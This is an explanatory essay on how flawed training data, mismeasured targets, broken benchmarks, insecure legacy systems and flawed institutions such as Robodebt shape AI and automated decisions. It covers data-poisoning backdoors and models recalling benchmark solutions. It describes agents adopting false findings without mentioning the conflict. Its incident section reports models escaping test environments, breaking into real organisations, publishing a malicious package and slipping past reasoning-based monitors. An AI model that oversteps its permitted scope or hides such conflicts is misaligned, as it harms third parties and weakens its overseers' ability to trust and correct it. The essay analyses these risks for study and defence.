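Flawed data can affect an AI system in three ways. A model may learn an error from its training text and repeat it. Its developers may train or test it with a measure that doesn't match what they want. Or a sound model may read a wrong record while it works. Correcting a record helps the next time an AI looks it up, but a model that learned an error in training keeps it until somebody changes the model.

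### A technique that doesn't exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory method. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two bacteriology papers from the 1950s read across a column break, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. Decades later, the phrase turned up in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, apparently through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

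The researchers tested which AI models had picked up the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it years later. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that many developers train on. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, and the publisher Elsevier had tried to justify it before issuing a correction.

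Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the error may now be permanent, but their test doesn't establish this. A model that continues a garbled passage may be reciting the passage as it appears online, and might still call the phrase nonsense if asked. The models they tested are also old, and newer ones can learn from articles that explain the mistake. Errors that nobody has noticed are more worrying because developers can't search for them. They can filter out a known phrase, though this would also remove the articles that explain it.

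### How few documents it takes

The microscopy phrase probably survived because it was so rare that hardly any text contradicted it. An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how little text can change a model in such a case. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary text plus a few planted documents. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

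The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Larger models trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The attack needed more than 100 documents at every model size, and 250 were enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or one in every 620,000. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. If so, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest.

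The experiment has important limits. Today's leading models are far larger than those tested, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, quietly approving certain claims. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

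The result also concerns sabotage, and honest mistakes are usually contradicted by more of the training data. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns from them. A web page that gives the wrong capital of France is outnumbered by millions that give the right one. The result therefore suggests most about obscure subjects, such as one county's benefit rules or the file format of a single old program, where the training data may include only a handful of documents.

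### Two equally sick patients

In other cases every record is accurate, but the developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict. By 2019, many US health systems used software to pick out patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one such product, which affected millions of people. The product predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be.

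Two people might have the same three chronic illnesses, equally severe. One lives near a clinic and gets $9,000 of care in a year. The other lives far away and loses a day's pay for every appointment, and so gets only $7,200 of care. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets extra help, even if the software predicted both costs exactly.

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Yet at any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help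 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and method but had the software predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. In a test on the manufacturer's own data, this cut the measured bias by 84%, whereas more accurate cost predictions would not have helped. Even a count of illnesses is an imperfect measure of health, because doctors can't record a condition in someone they never see.

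If someone asked a general-purpose model in 2026 to design the programme, it could probably explain why spending is a poor guide to illness. But software trained only to predict spending will still predict spending, however much it improves.

### Epic's sepsis tool, before and after

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a tool that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor later used its failure as an example in "AI as Normal Technology".

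*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the best-known independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, called the AUC, and Epic had reported 76–83%. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

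University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the tool's inaccuracy to how Epic identified and dated past cases. Epic identified the cases from hospital bills, but hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Clinicians least need warnings about those cases.

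Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| Result across the four systems | First version | Second version |
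|---|---|---|
| AUC | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis, if the tool is set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the local tuning at the same time, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much the better definition contributed.

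The new definition still depends on what clinicians noticed. In the evaluation by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a sample for culture and given antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the records would show no sepsis, and a tool that gave no alert would be scored as correct.

An old model can stay in use after a corrected version is released. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

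### Coding tests that reject correct answers

AI companies have had similar trouble with their own measures. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after experts had removed problems with unfair tests. It became a standard way to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. These made up at least 16% of the whole set.

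In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. Models could sometimes pass such tests by remembering the original solution, because developers train them on the public code the problems came from. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could recall specific details of at least some problems or solutions.

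OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too weak to detect incomplete solutions.

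Answer keys for database questions may be worse. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) cites error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% in two well-known sets.

These flaws affect AI behaviour through the decisions people base on the scores. OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a developer also trained models on similar tasks, it would reward them for guessing what a test checks for, even when the user asked for something else.

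### Records that point to the wrong answer

Even if a model has learned nothing false and its developers have measured it well, it still has to work with whatever is in the customer's files.

For *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) built a fictional company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, and asked AI agents questions about it. One question concerned a customer whose contract showed a service credit of 0%. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to a maximum of 15. Four months qualified, so the company owed the maximum of 15%, but an agent that trusted the contract record would answer 0%.

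The researchers tested six models, each in two agent programs, on eight questions of this kind, and every agent tried each question three times. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 attempts. A model can evidently be good at calculating from records but bad at identifying which ones are reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly answered 25 of 27 questions whose rules were written down, but it was right in only 6 of 24 attempts on these questions.

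Across 72 attempts at two of the questions, agents gave only one correct answer. One question asked which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. Only one offer was still valid on the signing date, but no record labelled it as the right one. The other required agents to notice that an old project plan had stopped changing and a new one had replaced it. The strongest models made fewer searches on these two questions than on any other and never declined to answer.

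Gruenbaum and colleagues work for the company that makes the benchmark, and eight questions about one invented company are a small sample. All 36 attempts at the project plan question failed, which may also mean that the question was unclear. But it is plausible that an agent would stop searching once it finds a reasonable-looking value in the expected place.

Medical agents have made similar mistakes with potentially worse consequences. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) gave agents cases containing a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body. Fixed rules and a second language model checked the agents' work, but 17.4% of these cases ended in a high-severity error. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, and did so just as often when they avoided a serious error as when they made one, so the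 difference lay in how they used the document after reading it.

### Whether more capable models notice

The more capable models clearly did better in the invented company. With the same records and tools, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were right in 12 to 18 of 24 attempts, while the four weaker models were right in no more than 6. In another question, two sales databases gave different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one of them named the other as the official source. Claude Fable 5.1 found the field and chose the right amount in all six attempts. The other five models did so only once in 30 attempts combined.

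Models have also helped to find flaws in the tests used to evaluate them. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro started with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers who reviewed the same 286 identified 249. OpenAI says such flaws have recently become easier to detect.

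A language model's access to evidence can matter as much as the model itself. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into the work of medical agents and asked language models, acting as judges, to find them. Judges that saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct cases as unsafe. Judges with access to clinical evidence were much more reliable, and together with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record, they caught 97% of the inserted errors.

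Showing the judges the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance. It also made them worse at spotting clinical values that the agent had reported incorrectly, possibly because a fluent explanation makes errors more convincing.

There is also evidence that capable models defer to false records. In a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents first read an X-ray and later received a false finding about it. The strongest model correctly noted that the patient's diaphragm had a normal dome shape, but after reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the dome was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist".

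When agents in the pilot adopted a false finding, they almost never mentioned that it conflicted with their earlier reading. In these cases, a human who read only the final explanation would usually see no sign of disagreement, and might even find invented visual details that supported the error. The result leaves out agents that kept to the right answer, so it doesn't show how often agents resist false findings.

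Larger models are not obviously safer from errors in training data. Souly and colleagues found that size gave no protection against planted data, and they cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were more susceptible to it. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps them retain both rare facts and rare falsehoods. These results don't show whether better models absorb more of the ordinary mistakes in their data. They may absorb fewer, since they have also learned more facts that would contradict a mistake.

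Recent experiments suggest that better models can catch many bad records if they have a reason to check and something to compare the records with. However, they often have no reason to check. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that models reliably spotted simple errors within one sentence of a medical note but often missed those that required linking several sentences. Models have improved since then, and the hard cases in 2026 are spread across several databases rather than several sentences.

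Agencies can make some of this easier without waiting for a better model. They can label which database is official, mark superseded documents, and require an agent to check important values against a second source. More checking takes longer and produces false alarms that someone must deal with.

Checking only for unusual values would miss many errors. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) examined property sales in two large commercial datasets and found that the vast majority of the discrepant records were not outliers. If a clerk enters a $301,000 sale as $310,000, the number doesn't look suspicious. An AI could find the mistake by comparing the entry with the county's own record of the sale, but not by examining the entry alone.

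A Californian clerk copied a driver's licence number with a 1 and a 7 swapped. An agent with access to the state's licence records could quickly find the error, but one that saw only the clerk's copy might have no reason to doubt it, because both versions look like licence numbers.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Some errors in inherited data can't be found by comparing records. Suppose 100 households apply for food aid with identical files, but ten have income from a job they didn't mention. An AI that reads only the files has no basis for treating any household differently. It would be wrong about ten households if it accepted them all and about 90 if it rejected them all. A more intelligent AI could estimate the share with unreported income more accurately, but it couldn't tell which ten households to ask about.

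An agent can find hidden errors once it has new information. If employers' wage reports cover eight of the ten hidden jobs, even a not very clever agent with access to those reports will find eight of the errors.

Real files are seldom identical, so this limit applies less often than it may seem. Rent that is higher than a household's declared income is a clue, and a capable model may notice much fainter ones. These clues usually justify asking a question rather than drawing a conclusion, since a relative might be paying the rent. Governments have demanded money that people did not owe because they treated mismatched records as proof.

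Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, estimated how much it matters for SNAP food aid whether the correct information is already on file. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay for part of those benefits. The study used government audits that recorded why each past payment was wrong. It assumed that an AI could find an error if a caseworker had mistyped the wages on a pay stub, by comparing the entry with the stub, but not if the applicant had never disclosed the job.

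The simulation covered 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above 6%. In each version, human reviewers checked what the AI or a statistical risk score pointed them to.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags errors visible in the case file | 19 |
| Risk scores choose cases for people to search | 25 |
| AI flags and risk scores together | 26 |
| AI flags, if the AI could also see the information that applicants left out or got wrong | 27 |

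The study didn't test a real AI. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI would flag 80% of the visible errors and that 80% of its flags would be right, so the table can't show how well current models would do. It is more useful for judging the value of information. Of the assumptions the study varied, the types of error an AI could detect made the biggest difference to what AI flags achieved alone.

In California, checking the AI's flags brought the simulated error rate below 6% with little staff time. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above the limit when reviewers ran out of errors the AI could detect. Reviewers who searched the cases themselves could lower it further, because in the simulation they also had some chance of finding undisclosed income. In the median jurisdiction where both approaches reached the target, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining AI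 flags with human searches.

An advanced AI could check or add to the file by asking the applicant a better question, calling the employer or requesting another blood test, if the agency or hospital gave it the authority. Greater intelligence would probably help most in working out which question would resolve the most uncertainty. But each new observation takes time, may intrude on someone's privacy, and depends on a person or instrument that can still supply the answer.

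Some missing facts are more urgent to collect than others because the people who know them will eventually leave. Experienced staff at California's benefits agency knew which alerts they could ignore, and an AI could ask them why while they still work there. After they retire, it would have to infer the reasons from what happened to old claims, if anyone recorded that.

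## What happens when AI agents act through insecure and ageing systems

An agent with accurate records can still do damage if the system it works through turns small mistakes into large ones. Engineers who study accidents judge safety by how machines, people and organisations interact. By that standard, judging whether an AI model is safe requires knowing what it is connected to.

### Accidents in which every part works

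NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors had measured a real jolt, and the software met its written requirements. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the crash to show that a system can fail even when none of its parts breaks.

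After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow similarly argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are. In what Perrow called a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Virginia's power grid showed tight coupling in July, when one wave of data-centre disconnections caused another.

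An old benefits system is complex but often loosely coupled. A clerk reads one screen before typing into another, and many changes wait for the nightly batch run. An AI agent that replaces the clerk removes some of that slack, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Leveson is less resigned to accidents than Perrow and treats safety as a problem of control. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this approach to AI. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Designers can't control the surroundings, so they list the states the system must never enter and add constraints to prevent them. A constraint can be technical, such as a spending limit in the software, or social, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments.

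According to Dobbe, a controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate model of it. Leveson found that accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match reality. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only whether a valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut, but it had stuck open and cooling water was escaping.

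### How one wrong guess can stop 31 payments

Suppose California's benefits agency had asked an AI agent to clear its "Truncate Address" queue, which held 6,142 items with addresses too long for the database. The agent would need to edit only one field. But suppose the mainframe had only one kind of staff login, which also let users close claims, and kept no copy of a claim from before it was closed.

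In 0.5% of cases, or 31 claims, the agent finds two addresses in a file, decides that the claim is a duplicate, and closes it. A new clerk might make the same mistake. That night the mainframe cancels the payments and sends the closures to other agencies' computers. Nobody notices until the claimants phone two weeks later, and staff must then rebuild each claim from paper.

| Change to the example | Claims wrongly closed | Claimants who miss a payment |
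|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| The model makes a fifth as many errors | 6 | 6 |
| An employee approves each closure and catches 90% of the errors | 3 | 3 |
| Staff check the log before each nightly run and can restore closed claims | 31 | 0 |
| The agent's login can edit only addresses | 0 | 0 |

The length of the queue is the only real figure in this example, but the example still shows why a better model may improve safety less than an undo button or a login with narrower permissions. The safety gained from a better model could also disappear if the agency responded by giving the agent five times as much work.

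Adding a login with narrower permissions to an old mainframe may be difficult. An easier solution is to put a small program between the agent and the mainframe. The program passes on address changes and refuses everything else, but somebody has to maintain it too.

### When models under test reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, among runs that its first search had missed.

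All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't define which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, it identified the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped after working out that they were real.

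Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which had apparently treated packages from the repository as safe to install. The model then used the company's leaked credentials to reach one of its databases.

In July, Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But by September, Anthropic thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task despite possible harm.

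Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The setting was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

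The setting also mattered. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. Opus 4.7 also went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Suppose one test environment in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and a model misuses it 80% of the time. That would produce 8 harmful runs per 1,000. The newer models' misuse rate of 30% would reduce this to 3, while making open connections ten times rarer instead would reduce it to 0.8. Doing both would reduce it to 0.3.

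Anthropic did not identify the first three incidents until July 24, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. It doesn't give the age of the systems, and new systems can also have weak passwords, so these cases are evidence about insecure systems more than about old ones.

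Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions while a model is working reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor needs evidence about the outside world that is independent of the model's reasoning, or it may repeat the model's mistake.

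In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. When AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. This is the clearest evidence that a model's conduct can be at fault, although AISI ran the test without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards.

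Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes a group of cases that the company considers much less serious. In these cases, models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told Philadelphia police that it might have information about a homicide.

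The false tip arrived on July 18 and went into a spam folder, according to *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so an ordinary spam filter had contained the mistake long before the company knew about it. The police heard about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

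### Old keys that become easier to break

Some inherited weaknesses are in well-designed systems. One example is RSA, an encryption method from 1977 that still protects much of the internet. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can forge the owner's digital signature or read messages meant for the owner. Longer keys are harder to factor.

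The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits using its AI agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, so AI made a known attack cheaper without new mathematics.

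By the usual formula for the best public factoring method, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now do it. A 2048-bit key, the common length today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one.

Google DeepMind's agents then found new weaknesses in the shorter keys. Working with cryptographers, they made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys, though keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). One forgery still takes about four billion requests (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). That would take 46 days on a device that answers 1,000 requests a second. On an older device that answers 50 a second, it would take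 about two and a half years, and the owner might notice the traffic.

NIST, the US standards agency, told federal agencies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013. Old keys stay in use despite such advice, partly because a weak key works until somebody exploits it, so replacing it brings no visible benefit. Many organisations also don't know where all their keys are. A server that drops an old method also cuts off every customer whose device supports nothing newer.

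Hardware is even harder to change. Many devices install an update only if it has a valid signature, and the manufacturer may have built the method for checking that signature into a chip. The owner then can't change the method without replacing the chip or the device. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes security executive Keenan Skelly, whose examples include laptops, routers, firewalls and the badge reader at the front door.

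Longer RSA keys may also soon be inadequate. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't identify the affected methods and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. But they are moving their own systems to new methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

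The new methods are called post-quantum cryptography because mathematicians designed them to resist future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the newly found weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies have called for a faster switch.

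The move to quantum-resistant encryption has a long way to go. One security firm told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees across its customers still use 2048-bit RSA and none are quantum-resistant. An executive order this year moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). A device bought today that lasts ten years would still be in use six years after that deadline. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

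Newer cryptography isn't necessarily stronger. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, had been through two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics after about 60 hours of work. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the discovery cut the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic also weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards but did not produce a practical attack.

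RSA at least has withstood almost 50 years of attacks. If AI keeps finding mathematical weaknesses, organisations will need to be able to replace any cryptographic method quickly, including the ones they are adopting now. Old systems are worst at this because their designers often assumed that one method would last as long as the machine.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI can also find flaws in old software, which can help both the software's owners and attackers. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. The systems found 54 of the flaws and fixed 43 of those. Models have become much better since then, and OpenAI's escape in July showed that they can exploit previously unknown flaws.

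Installing a security fix often takes longer than writing it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread around the world. The attack disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England. Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the fix.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Suppose they need 40 days to turn that information into an attack, and a hospital needs 60 days to test and install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital's to 30, the hospital is twice as fast but exposed for 28 days. To be exposed for less than 20 days, it would have to test and install the fix in less than 22.

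AI could help a hospital reach that speed by testing the fix on a copy of its systems. But staff may still have to wait until nobody is using a scanner to restart it, and a machine whose manufacturer has closed may never get a fix.

Active software projects such as curl have better prospects, because their developers fix bugs constantly. An old program also has a limited number of flaws if nobody adds new code, so a few years of intensive AI searching could make it much safer. Machine-checked proofs and memory-safe languages could remove some kinds of flaw before anyone finds them. Repairs are therefore likely to keep pace in software with busy maintainers and automatic updates, but unlikely to in hospital equipment, factory controls and government mainframes. There is still little evidence about the overall balance.

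### Whether old systems spread harm or slow it down

Some people expect old systems to make advanced AI more dangerous by giving it weak points to exploit. Others expect old systems to limit the damage because AI can't easily reach or understand them.

Old equipment has sometimes limited damage. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of systems at electricity companies in western Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours because crews could drive to the substations and close the switches by hand. The US Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, and its officers thought the system's age and lack of an internet connection helped protect it.

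The owner of a system can be mistaken about whether it is isolated. Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed for months that their test environments were cut off from the internet, even though both were expert organisations and were testing models that were good at breaking into computers. An agency that last checked its network ten years ago has less reason to be confident. Deliberate isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of an environment designed to contain them.

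Incompatibility with newer technology also protects old systems less than it used to. COBOL once kept out attackers who hadn't learned it, but current models can read and write it well. Agencies may remove the remaining barriers themselves when they connect AI agents to old mainframes, usually to make the mainframes easier to reach. If an agent's login has broad permissions, an attacker who takes control of the agent gets those permissions too.

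The evidence that old systems add danger is broader than the evidence that their age protects them. Most of the federal systems that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) listed as the worst had known security holes, WannaCry spread through computers that nobody had updated, and some devices can't change their cryptography. Age does give some protection, but it is narrower and shrinks as AI models improve and owners add connections to old systems.

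In the favourable cases, a delay, a separate network or a manual control usually protected people. A modern system can have all of these, but owners can lose them by accident when they modernise. For example, California's nightly run gives staff a few hours to cancel a bad change before it reaches other agencies. Staff would lose those hours if a replacement sent every change immediately, so its designers would have to include a delay deliberately.

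## What automated decisions do inside flawed institutions

Giving staff a few hours to cancel a bad change helps only if someone notices the problem and has the power to act. In Australia, the government's own lawyers questioned the calculation behind a debt collection scheme before it began, but from 2015 to 2019 the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients.

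### How Robodebt invented debts

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office's income figures covered much longer periods, usually a year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread each person's tax office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what that person had reported.

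Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person seems to have hidden that much income every fortnight while on benefits.

If the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850, even though the person was entitled to the full benefit. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because averaging understates income only in the fortnights when the person wasn't claiming the benefit.

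Averaging income works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term jobs. Before Robodebt, staff rarely used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other evidence supported the result.

The agency first sent a letter asking the person to explain the mismatch. People who didn't reply, or who no longer had their old payslips, could receive a debt based on the average. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the agency, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*. Averaging, though a rule for exceptional cases, could therefore decide a large share of the total.

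The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government promised to refund that money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme was meant to save money, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

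### Who knew

Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about the income averaging in 2017. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. But people inside the government had already known about the problem for years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced the warnings back to 2014. That year, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared debts calculated by averaging with ones that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law.

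The first department responded by removing the word "averaging" from its proposal but keeping the method. The version that went to a cabinet committee in 2015 contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission concluded that one official had set out to mislead the cabinet.

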